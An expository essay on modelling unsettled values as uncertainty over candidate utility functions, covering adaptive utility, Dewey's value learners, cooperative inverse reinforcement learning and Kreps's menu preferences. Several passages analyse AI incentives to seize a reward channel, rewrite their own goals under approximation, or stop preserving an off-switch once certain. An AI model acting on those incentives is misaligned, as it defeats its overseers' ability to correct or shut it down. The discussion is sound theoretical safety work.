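# Modelling value development as uncertainty over a fixed set of utility functions

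## Unsettled values and the proposal to treat them as uncertainty

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with what the agent believes and wants. The standard version, expected utility theory, takes those wants as fixed from the start. This doesn't fit many agents, such as children, converts and students halfway through a degree, whose values may still be forming. One way to bring them under the standard theory is to treat unsettled values as uncertainty about which utility function is the right one. The agent assigns a probability to each utility function on a list and follows a rule for revising the probabilities as evidence comes in. How well this works depends on what kind of change the agent is going through, because people use "value development" for several quite different things.

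### Expected utility

Outcomes are the ways things may turn out that matter to the agent. Probabilities measure how likely she takes each outcome to be if she picks a given option. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for what she prefers. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

EU(option) = p₁ × u(outcome₁) + p₂ × u(outcome₂) + …

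A rational agent, on this theory, prefers the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing whether to take an umbrella on a stroll, to which we can add numbers. Suppose a dry walk without an umbrella has a utility of 10, a walk with one has a utility of 7 in any weather, and getting soaked has a utility of 0. If the chance of rain is 0.2, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Taking it has an expected utility of 7, so the walker should leave it.

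These numbers have to represent more than a ranking. Suppose that one pair of outcomes has utilities of 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second pair now averages 5 and comes out ahead. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved this problem by using preferences between gambles to assign the numbers. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4. The two scales hold the same information, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do.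 Because the zero and the unit are free choices, we can't tell from the numbers whether one person's 10 is more or less than another's.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if she were maximising expected utility exactly when her preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
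- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when someone mixes the same third prize into both at the same odds.

Completeness is the condition that matters most for an agent with unsettled values, although independence has drawn the most famous counterexamples. She may have no view on whether a life of music is better than a life of mathematics, and many philosophers think rationality does not require her to have one. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other conditions. She could usually fill them in more than one way, and different ways give different utility functions. So an agent with gaps looks a little like an agent with a list of candidate utility functions,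 though nothing so far gives the candidates probabilities.

### Why beliefs move and utilities stay put

Leonard Savage's framework in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic treatment of choice without given probabilities, separates beliefs from desires. The agent has beliefs about states of the world, which are things she cannot control and is unsure about, such as whether it will rain. Her desires are about outcomes, such as a wet walk or a dry one. Evidence about the weather therefore changes only her beliefs.

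The change follows Bayes' rule. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. If dark clouds come before 80% of wet afternoons and 20% of dry ones, a walker who sees dark clouds should move her probability of rain from 0.2 to

P(rain | clouds) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

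Leaving the umbrella behind now has an expected utility of 5 and taking it still has 7, so her preference has reversed without any change in her utility function.

Expected utility theory keeps the utility function fixed partly because it is a minimal account of rationality. It tests whether an agent's attitudes cohere and leaves open which desires she ought to have. It has a rule for how evidence should change her probabilities, but no matching rule for her utilities. The online dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* also sets out an argument that a rational agent would resist changing her utility function. She has to judge any proposed change by her current utility function, and a later self with other goals will usually do less for her present ones. The dialogue allows for exceptions. Two agents in conflict may each do better by moving a little towards the other's preferences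 than by fighting. An agent may also find that the concepts in which she framed her preferences do not fit the world, and then she has to rework the preferences along with the concepts.

That argument is good for an agent who already has a utility function, but it gives no guidance to someone who is still acquiring one. One speaker in the dialogue distinguishes a weak and a strong form of this complaint. In the weak form, expected utility theory fails only while an agent is growing up. The speaker defends the strong form, in which the theory is inadequate for an agent's whole life because agents keep meeting things towards which they have not yet formed any evaluative stance. The speaker admits that how often this happens to a given person is an empirical question, and the dialogue contains a bet on "pretty frequent" but no data.

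### A school-leaver with four options

A hypothetical school-leaver can choose a music place, a mathematics place, a general course with some of both, or a year of nursing work. At first, she takes two views of her own values seriously, one on which music matters most (u1) and one on which mathematics does (u2), and gives each a probability of 0.5. She may later come to hold a third utility function (u3), on which nursing matters most, but it is not among the views she starts with.

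| Utility function | Music place (a) | Mathematics place (b) | General course (c) | Year of nursing work (d) | Probability at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| u2 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| u3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | not on the list |

The table puts all three functions on one scale, so a 10 in one row counts as much as a 10 in another. This is a substantial assumption that the modeller has to defend, because the zero and unit of a utility function can be chosen freely.

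### Four kinds of value development

Suppose that a year later the school-leaver wants something that she did not want before. At least four different histories could lie behind this.

She may have learned a fact. Suppose u1 was hers all along and she loves playing in an orchestra. If she finds out that the music college has disbanded its orchestra, she will turn the place down, but her end will not have changed. The walker with the umbrella changed in the same way. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, calls this kind of preference change extrinsic, meaning that a change of belief induces it, and distinguishes it from intrinsic change. Even a change that looks deep can be of this kind. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes someone who wants to come to enjoy exercise so that she will exercise more and be healthier.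 If she succeeds, she will have a new pleasure, but she sought it only to improve her health, which she already valued.

The school-leaver may have discovered which value she held. In this history, she could describe a life of music and a life of mathematics perfectly well but did not know which she cared about more. A summer of daily practice settled it by improving her beliefs about her values, which stayed the same. This makes sense only if there was something to discover, and decision theorists disagree about that. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, contrasts a realist reading of decision theory, on which an agent's utilities come first and her preferences between actions follow from them, with a constructivist reading, on which preferences come first and utilities represent them. A realist can easily say that she is ignorant of her own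 utility function. For a constructivist, she is ignorant of it only if she does not know her own preferences, and many constructivists think she can learn those by watching what she chooses. Pettigrew also distinguishes a utility that the agent does not know from one that is not yet determined, which leaves her nothing to find out.

Her taste may have changed. She preferred music then and prefers mathematics now, and she was not mistaken either time. New information can cause such a change without being a reason for it. A sailor who survives a shipwreck may stop liking the sea, although she learned nothing new about the risks. In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain behaviour without changes of taste. They explained a growing heroin habit, for example, by a constant demand for "euphoria", which takes more heroin to produce after past use. With enough hidden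 goods of this kind, one can probably redescribe any change of taste as a response to new circumstances, but that doesn't make the redescription true. Heroin acts on the brain, and it probably changes what the user wants too.

She may instead have formed a value that she could not have described before. Nursing was always among her options, and she rated it at 0. After some months on a ward, she cares about something in the work for which she previously had no concept. Callard distinguishes ambition from aspiration: an ambitious person already has her values, though they are hard to fulfil, whereas an aspiring person is trying to acquire a new intrinsic value. The table slightly overstates what the school-leaver could have anticipated. Anyone could have written down the row 0, 0, 2, 10 at the start, since it only assigns numbers to four options that she knew about. But she did not understand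 why somebody would have those numbers, so she had no reason to put them on the list.

These histories can look alike from the outside. A parent who hears only that she has turned down the place to study music cannot tell whether she learned a fact about the college, found out that music was never what she cared about most, or stopped caring about it.

### The proposal and the objection

Philosophers have worked out the idea of being uncertain about one's own utilities most fully for the decision whether to become a parent. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some people cannot make this decision rationally by the standard method, because it requires them to know how much they would value being a parent, and they can learn that only by becoming one. Pettigrew's answer, which he calls the Fine-Graining Response, is to include the unknown utility in the description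 of each state of the world. The agent replaces the single state "my application to adopt succeeds" with three states, in which it succeeds and parenthood is worth −12, 3 or 10 to her. She then knows the utility of every outcome, because each description contains it, but she still needs the probabilities. Suppose that she is sure of success, and that testimony from existing parents indicates that parenthood is worth −12 for 30% of them, 3 for 60% and 10 for 10%. If she uses those proportions as her probabilities, the expected utility of applying is 0.3 × −12 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

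Paul accepts that an agent can divide up the states this way and assign them probabilities, but she objects that someone who makes such a choice from statistics about other people is alienated from her own decision. This objection is about where the probabilities come from, so it doesn't rule out the method if the agent has better evidence about herself. A more important limit here is that Pettigrew's paper covers only experiences that teach the agent something she could not otherwise know. He sets aside Paul's other category, experiences that change what a person values, so applying the method to every kind of value development requires a further step.

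The proposal treats all four kinds as uncertainty over a fixed set of utility functions. Before any learning, the modeller lists or defines the candidates (the candidate set) and gives each a probability (the prior). Evidence then changes those probabilities by the same rule that changed the walker's probability of rain. Daniel Dewey suggested a design like this for artificial agents in 2011, as the LessWrong page *Value learning* recounts, and some philosophers treat moral uncertainty, doubt about which moral theory is true, in a similar way. Learning facts about the world requires nothing new. The proposal suits self-discovery best, because the answer already exists and the agent is looking for it. A change of taste requires candidates that rank whole histories, so that one of them can rate music highly before a certain date and mathematics highly after it. The proposal models the formation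 of a new value as a late rise in the probability of a candidate that was in the set from the start, with a small probability. This approach is attractive because one well-understood rule covers all four kinds, and because an agent who expects her values to shift can already take this into account when she chooses.

The objection is that the list never included values the school-leaver could not have described. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among candidates that already have some. She starts with u1 and u2, and whatever happens to her on the ward, her probabilities for those two will still add up to 1. Making the list longer may not be enough. Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values*, points out that a utility function assigns numbers to a set of possible worlds, and that this set depends on the agent's language, meaning all the concepts she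 has put together. New understanding changes that language and so changes which values are possible for her. If so, no list she draws up in her old concepts contains the new value. Benson-Tilsen does not conclude that her values must then change. The agent might follow the new understanding only where it describes consequences in a way that has an unambiguous meaning in her old terms, and go on judging them by her old values.

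## Writing the model down

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a version of this model in the 1970s, well before it reached the literature on artificial agents. They called it adaptive utility. In their version, a person begins unsure of her own utility function and learns it from experience by Bayes' rule, much as she might learn how often it rains in a new town.

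### Adaptive utility

Most of the formal groundwork came later, in a doctoral thesis. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, uses the letter θ (theta) for the person's "state of mind", the unknown fact about what she truly prefers. Each possible θ has its own utility function, u(r | θ), which gives the utility of a reward r if θ is the true state of mind. Her adaptive utility for r is the average of these functions, weighted by her present probabilities:

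adaptive utility of r = P(θ₁) × u(r | θ₁) + P(θ₂) × u(r | θ₂) + …

The average only makes sense if the functions share a scale, as the school-leaver's do by assumption. Houlding also assumes that the school-leaver has no control over θ. She can't choose whether she truly prefers apples to bananas, and as she finds out which she prefers, only the probabilities change, not the preference itself.

For a single decision this adds nothing to the ordinary theory. She averages the functions, treats the average as her utility function and picks the best option. The difference appears when she has several decisions to make and can learn from the early ones. Houlding's running example is a woman buying fruit for lunch who has eaten many apples and no bananas. An apple is worth 1 to her. A banana is worth either 0 or 2, and eating one will tell her which. Let p be her probability that it is worth 0.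 If she has only one lunch to buy, she should choose the banana when p is below 1/2. If she has n lunches to buy, starting with a banana has an expected utility of

p × (n − 1) + (1 − p) × 2n.

In the bad case she gets nothing from one lunch and goes back to apples, and in the good case she gets 2 every day. Eating apples throughout gives a total of n. Starting with the banana is better whenever p is less than n/(n + 1), so with nine lunches ahead she should try one even if she is 89% sure it will be worth nothing to her. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes early exploration of this kind as an investment that yields information.

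The prospect of learning should affect her first choice only if that choice affects what she learns. If a friend is going to give her the same information about bananas whatever she buys today, she should buy whichever fruit looks better now, because her present probabilities already average over everything the friend might tell her. The founders of the theory had claimed that even then her first choice could differ from the ordinary one, and Houlding corrects them.

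Early lessons are usually worth more than late ones. In another of Houlding's examples, someone runs an unreliable machine for three periods and may replace it once, at a price that falls each period. She knows how unreliable it is but not how much that bothers her. If she could learn nothing about how much she minds, she should replace the machine at once, for a total utility of −1.5. But running it for one period will show her whether she minds more or less than she expected, so she should keep it for that period and then decide, which raises the expected total to −1.42. The lesson is worth about 0.06 in the first period, 0.04 in the second, and nothing in the third, when she has no decision left to improve.

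It is less clear that people do this. Houlding asks why anyone would test-drive a car if she already knew her preferences, but a test drive also teaches her facts about the car. The thesis also describes a study by Erdem and Keane of three years of detergent purchases in the United States. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they maximise immediate utility. This is some evidence that people explore, but I would not read it as evidence that they explore their own values, since someone who buys a new detergent may just want to know how well it cleans.

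### Dewey's three agents

Adaptive utility was a theory of how people choose among goods. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) instead compares three designs for very capable artificial agents. In each design, the agent alternates between acting and observing, and the full sequence of its actions and observations is its interaction history, h. For each possible next action, a, the agent considers every complete history that could follow, multiplies the number its design assigns to that history by the history's probability, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. The designs differ only in the number they assign to a complete history.

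A reward maximiser uses the rewards it receives. In simplified notation:

value of a = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × (r₁ + r₂ + …)

The sign Σₕ means "add up over all complete histories h". P(h | past, a) is the probability of h, given everything that has happened so far and the action a. The terms r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in h. Rewards are numbers that the agent receives as part of its observations, and its designers intend them to measure how well it is doing.

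Dewey rejects this design because the agent's goal is to receive high rewards, which is not a goal people have. If the agent could get more reward by taking control of the device that sends the rewards than by doing the work, the formula would assign a higher value to taking control.

An observation-utility maximiser replaces the rewards with a utility function, U, of the whole history:

value of a = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × U(h)

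U(h) is a single number for the complete history h, and the designer chooses U once. Since h contains the agent's own actions, U can give a low score to any history in which the agent interferes with its own signals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives this as the main advantage of utility functions over rewards. But somebody has to write U out correctly before the agent starts, and often nobody knows how to do that.

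The value learner is for that case. It has a candidate set instead of one function:

value of a = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ U(h) × P(U | h)

The inner sum, Σᵤ, runs over the candidates. U(h) is the score that candidate U gives to history h, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the correct utility function, given everything that happens in h. The agent multiplies the two for each candidate and adds up the products. The evidence model is the rule that supplies P(U | h) for every history. Dewey claims that a value learner can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, as long as its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. The function must also be in the candidate set, since the inner sum includes only candidates.

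A companion note credited to Dewey replaces histories with whole possible worlds and uses the probability that u is correct given that the agent is in world w. For example, if an AI system trusts its programmers completely, a candidate that ranks giving people cake above giving them death has probability 1 in a world where the programmers have said that cake is better, and probability 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. According to the note, the modeller still has to represent the worlds and the candidates, decide whether "correct" means true or only believed by humans, find the probabilities, and justify adding different utility functions together.

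### What learning is worth

If the school-leaver has to enrol today, with u1 and u2 still equally likely, she will know no more about her values when she enrols than she does now. Her options are then worth:

- music place: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- mathematics place: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5
- general course: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6
- year of nursing work: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

She should take the general course. But suppose she can first spend a summer practising daily, which will show her whether her utility function is u1 or u2. She will then take the music place if it is u1 or the mathematics place if it is u2. Either choice would be worth 10, so the plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Learning first is therefore worth 10 − 6 = 4, and she should be willing to give up anything less than 4 units of utility for the summer.

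This result depends on the value learner scoring each possible future with the probabilities she will have at the end of it. Her formula does this because P(U | h) is the probability of U given the whole of h, including the part that has not happened yet. If she used today's probabilities instead, a summer of practice would score 5 whether she then took the music place or the mathematics place. The plan to learn first would therefore be worth 5, less than the 6 she gets from the general course, so she would turn down a free chance to find out what she wants.

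The online post *Value learners & wireheading* has a similar example, in which a drone must deliver a sandwich but does not know whether its owner is at home or at work. The drone can check, for a small penalty. Its present utility function is split evenly between the two destinations, so neither scores higher and checking has no benefit. The drone will accept the penalty only if it scores each future using what it will have learned by then.

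A value learner wants to learn its values for the same reason the walker in the earlier example would look at the sky. An agent can always ignore free evidence and act as she would have without it, so the evidence can't lower the expected utility of her best plan. That expected utility rises only if some result would change her choice. Houlding extends this standard result from evidence about the world to evidence about one's own utilities.

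Weak evidence may therefore be worth nothing. Suppose the summer points to the right function 80% of the time. She will finish it with a probability of 0.8 for one candidate, and the matching place will be worth 8, so the summer is worth 2. If it is right only 55% of the time, the matching place will be worth 5.5. She will then take the general course whatever happens, so the summer is worth nothing. The evidence can help her only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

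The rule that free evidence can't hurt has exceptions. Houlding mentions a discovery that is itself upsetting, and one that makes the person forget something else she knew. In these cases the evidence isn't free, because getting it changes more than her beliefs.

### When the values belong to someone else

In an assistance game the unknown utility function is another person's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. The game begins with a random draw of a state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes the human's reward function. Only the human sees θ, but both know the probabilities used to draw it. At each step both see the state, both act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ is the robot's. The possible values of θ are the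 candidate set, and the robot's main evidence about them is what the human does. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

In the paper's small example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts with every θ equally likely, and expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. If she makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 90 × 5/6 = 75, while 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes staples. If she makes one of each, the average is 1/2. Ninety of either kind then have an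 expected value of 45, while 50 of each are still worth 50, so the robot compromises for the same reason that the school-leaver takes the general course. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the average of the reward functions it hasn't ruled out.

The human can also do better by choosing her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. A robot that assumed she chose the best option for herself without considering its response would misread her preference.

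Assistance games became influential in AI safety partly because of what they imply about off-switches. Suppose a robot thinks that an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot leaves the decision to a human who knows which case is real, she will stop it in the bad case, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) restates this lesson, saying that a robot can have a reason to preserve the switch if it is uncertain about the human's utility and treats her decision to shut it down as evidence. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain, and it weakens if the human is likely to press the switch by mistake.

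Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the two-player problem reduces to a problem for a single planner who cannot see θ, and that the robot need only keep track of the state of the world and its own beliefs about θ. This makes the problem much simpler, but it can still be very hard to solve exactly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes optimal assistance as intractable in general, but identifies one class of games that a robot can solve exactly, in which the human picks an action that reveals her goal and the robot infers it in a single step.

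The assistance game is a poor fit for the school-leaver herself, because its human already knows θ and θ never changes. She is more like a player who doesn't yet know her own θ. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions a more basic assumption of the game, that the human has a utility function at all, even if the robot is uncertain which one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there may be no true utility function to estimate. The same doubt applies to Houlding's state of mind and to Dewey's candidates, so treating the unknown function as another person's doesn't avoid it.

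Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly fix the robot's objective, which is to maximise a person's reward. Only its estimate of that reward changes. A robot that watches her in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. Similarly, every value learner has a fixed objective and updates only its estimates, even when it is learning about itself.

### One fixed function after all

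The inner sum in the value learner's formula deserves a name of its own. Call it M:

M(h) = Σᵤ U(h) × P(U | h)

Pick any complete history h. Each candidate U gives it a definite number, because the candidates are fixed functions. The evidence model gives each candidate a definite probability for that history, because the modeller has to specify those probabilities for every history in advance. So M(h) is also a definite number, and it depends on nothing except h. Putting M back into the formula gives

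value of a = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × M(h).

This is the formula for an observation-utility maximiser, with M in place of U. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser whose one fixed utility function is a mixture of the candidates. Conversely, any observation-utility maximiser is a value learner with a single candidate of probability 1, so the two designs can produce exactly the same behaviour.

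Several writers have noticed this. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the same reduction for reward functions of complete histories. *Value learners & wireheading* recommends comparing Dewey's second and third formulas to see it, and a reader of Dewey's note on worlds objected that its weighted sum was "just a complicatedly-written utility function". Houlding comes close to the same point in economics, noting that the function a person maximises does not change if her beliefs about θ count as an input to her adaptive utility function.

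For the school-leaver, M fits in a small table. Each cell is a complete history, made up of what happened over the summer and what she then chose. The table assumes that the summer settles what she values and that she learns nothing more about her values by enrolling somewhere.

| What happened first | Music place | Mathematics place | General course | Year of nursing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
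| No summer of practice | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| The summer showed that u1 is hers | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| The summer showed that u2 is hers | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

She has the same twelve numbers in September as she had in June, before she had learned anything. If what she learns over the summer favours mathematics, the mathematics place will be worth more to her than it was in June, but only because she has found out which row she is in. The walker changed their mind about the umbrella for the same kind of reason.

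P(U | h) can come from any rule that assigns probabilities to the candidates for each complete history, not just Bayes' rule. Even a foolish rule will produce some M, so the reduction does not guarantee that the agent is learning anything true about its values.

### What this gains and what it concedes

The main advantage of this model is stability. Unlike the school-leaver, someone who knows that his utility function will change from u1 to u2 on the first of September has aims that conflict over time. In August, he values the music place at 10 and the mathematics place at 0. He can see that he will choose mathematics after the change, so he has a reason to sign a binding contract with the music college before then. His August and September selves would each gain by restricting the other's choices.

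The school-leaver has no such conflict. In June she already wants her September self to act on whatever the summer reveals, because M scores that plan highest. She also has no general motive to rewrite her own goals. Suppose somebody offers her a pill that would make her want a life in music, and her evidence model does not treat the pill's effect as evidence about her values. Taking the pill and then the music place is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than the general course and much less than the summer of practice, so she declines. If her evidence model did count the new desire as proof of u1, the same history would score 10 and she would have a reason to take the pill. Armstrong and colleagues set out to exclude this sort of manipulation.

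This stability holds for the exact formula, which no realistic agent could compute because it sums over every possible complete history. *Value learners & wireheading* shows how a natural approximation can lose it. Suppose an agent looks only three years ahead. It might take out a loan that falls due just after those three years and plan to enjoy the money until then. But two years later, it will still look three years ahead, so it will start saving to repay the loan. Today's agent would prefer its later self to look only one year ahead, so it has a motive to modify itself. The post concludes that value learners have attractive properties but "do not play well with approximation".

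The drawback is that very little in the model develops. The school-leaver already gave a score of 10 to the history in which the summer favours mathematics and she takes the mathematics place, so discovering that u2 is hers does not make her start to value a life in mathematics. This is a fair description of self-discovery.

The model is a stranger description of a change of taste. Houlding leaves such changes to theories of "evolving" utility, in which true preferences can alter. The founders of adaptive utility had cited fads and fashions in its support, but Houlding replies that a fashion is more likely to be a change in what people want than in their beliefs about what they want. That seems right to me. Dewey's formula can accommodate a change of taste only if the candidate utility functions already include it. M then covers both tastes from the start, and the agent's deepest preferences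 remain fixed.

One of the evolving-utility theories requires neither a candidate set nor a forecast of how a person's preferences will change. Under this rule, which Houlding attributes to Witsenhausen, a person makes each choice as if her present preferences will last, and re-examines them at the next choice. However, she may make early commitments that are hard to undo. A school-leaver who followed this rule would treat her present average as her settled view, enrol on the general course, and see no reason to spend the summer finding out more.

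The nursing column of the table is 0 in every row, and any rows added for what she might experience on a ward would also have a 0 in that column. Critics object that even when the candidate set is rich enough, a learning rule fixed in advance hides how values form instead of explaining it.

The reduction also limits what an observer can infer. A second school-leaver might never have been uncertain about her values and simply have the utility function in the table, on which a music place is worth 10 after one kind of summer, 0 after another and 5 with no summer at all. Given the same beliefs about how the summer will go, she will practise when the first school-leaver practises and enrol where the first one enrols, so an observer can't tell from their choices which of them is still finding out what she wants.

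## Checking whether an agent's choices fit the model

The school-leaver's final choice of a place shows little about whether she is still finding out what she wants, but her earlier decisions about which places to keep open show more. Suppose that in June she pays deposits to both the music college and the mathematics department, although she can enrol at only one. She apparently thinks she might want either by September. Economists have proved that if an agent's preference for keeping options open meets a few conditions, she behaves exactly as if she had a set of possible future utility functions in mind and planned for all of them. This is the strongest formal support for the model, because the modeller can derive the candidate set from the agent's choices instead of assuming it.

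### Choosing a menu first

The economist David Kreps began this work in 1979. In his model, an agent first chooses a menu, which is a set of options, and later picks one option from it. The modeller sees only how she ranks the menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend Kreps's results and give the example of someone who must decide now which dishes will be available at a dinner several months away.

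Write x ≻ y if she strictly prefers menu x to menu y, x ∼ y if she is indifferent, and x ⪰ y if she likes x at least as much as y. Suppose she knows exactly how she will rank two dishes, b and b′, on the night. A menu is then worth as much to her as the best dish on it, since that is the one she will eat. If she will prefer b, adding b′ changes nothing and {b, b′} ∼ {b}. If she will prefer b′, then {b, b′} ∼ {b′}. In neither case is the longer menu strictly better than both of the short ones. So if her choices show that

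{b, b′} ≻ {b} and {b, b′} ≻ {b′},

no single later preference can explain them. She must be allowing for one future in which she eats b and another in which she eats b′.

The school-leaver's numbers follow the same pattern. Suppose she will know by September whether her utility function is u1 or u2, which are equally likely, and will then pick the best place still open to her.

| Menu | Worth if u1 is hers | Worth if u2 is hers | Average |
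|---|---|---|---|
| {music} | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| {mathematics} | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| {general course} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {music, general course} | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| {music, mathematics} | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| {music, mathematics, general course} | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Holding both specialist places is worth twice as much as holding either one alone. The general course is useful as a fallback if she has only one specialist place, but adds nothing if she has both. Adding the year of nursing work would not improve any of these menus.

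### Kreps's conditions and his theorem

With a finite number of options, Kreps needs three conditions on the ranking of menus:

- She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are transitive. (Theories of incomplete preferences drop the first half of this.)
- Extra options never hurt: if x contains everything in y, then x ⪰ y.
- A useless addition stays useless: if x ∼ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ∼ x ∪ y ∪ z for every menu z. The sign ∪ means "together with".

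The third condition is the least obvious. The general course adds nothing to {music, mathematics}, because in each possible future one of those two is better. This is still true when the menu also includes the nursing year, so the general course must still add nothing. A diner would break this condition if he saw no point in adding fish to a menu of steak but wanted the fish once salad was also available. He would have to care about something besides the dish he ends up eating, such as the variety on the menu.

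Kreps proved that an agent meets these conditions exactly when there is a set S and a utility function U(·, s) for each s in S such that she ranks menus by

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), where the maximum is over the options b in x.

The formula adds up, over all members of S, the utility of the best option on the menu under that member. Each possible later preference is a subjective state. The formula contains no separate probabilities, which can be treated as equal or as already multiplied into the utilities. In the latter case, the school-leaver's two functions enter it as 0.5 × u1 and 0.5 × u2.

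The hard part of the proof is building the utility functions from the ranking alone. The modeller takes any menu and adds every option that would not improve it. By the third condition, adding all of these at once doesn't improve it either. The result is called a full menu. For each full menu, the modeller creates one subjective state in which the options on that menu have a utility of 0 and all the others share a single positive number. A menu then has positive utility in that state only if it contains an option from outside the full menu, which the agent would count as an improvement on the full menu. The modeller chooses the positive numbers by starting with the best full menus and working down, setting each number so that its menu's total puts it in the right place in the ranking. This always works with finitely many options.

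For the school-leaver, this construction produces six subjective states, although she began with two candidates. In each state, she is indifferent between several of her options. The six states reproduce her ranking of menus perfectly, but they are clearly not a list of the values she is considering.

### Different sets, same choices

Dekel and colleagues show that an agent's preferences may not determine a unique set of subjective states. Their example is an agent who has three options, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and prefers longer menus to shorter ones. The table gives two different sets of subjective states that both fit her preferences.

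| Option | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | ŝ₁ | ŝ₂ | ŝ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| b₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the first set, any menu of one option scores 4, any menu of two scores 5, and the full menu scores 6. With the second set, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank menus by number of options, so they predict the same choices between menus. But they share no later preference, because every state in the first set has a tie and no state in the second does. Combining all six states gives a third set that fits just as well.

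The agent's choices in this example don't show whether she allows for three future preferences or six, so we can't use that number to measure how unsettled her values are. A value learner's mixture utility is a weighted sum, so a modeller would also want to test whether an agent adds up the utilities of her possible futures, but choices can't show this either. Dekel and colleagues describe an agent who multiplies two of these utilities together and then adds the third, and another set of utility functions reproduces her choices by addition alone.

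### Menus of lotteries

The solution is to let menus contain lotteries as well as definite options. Suppose the agent can have either b₁ or a fair coin toss between b₂ and b₃. How much would she pay to add a second coin toss, between b₁ and b₂, to that menu? A coin toss is worth the average of its two prizes, so the utilities are as follows.

| Item on the menu | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | ŝ₁ | ŝ₂ | ŝ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
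| b₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between b₂ and b₃ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss between b₁ and b₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the first set of states, both menus are worth 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5, because the extra coin toss is never better than both of the other items. With the second set, the shorter menu is worth 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the longer one 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5, because the extra coin toss is the best item in state ŝ₂. Only an agent with the second set would pay for the addition.

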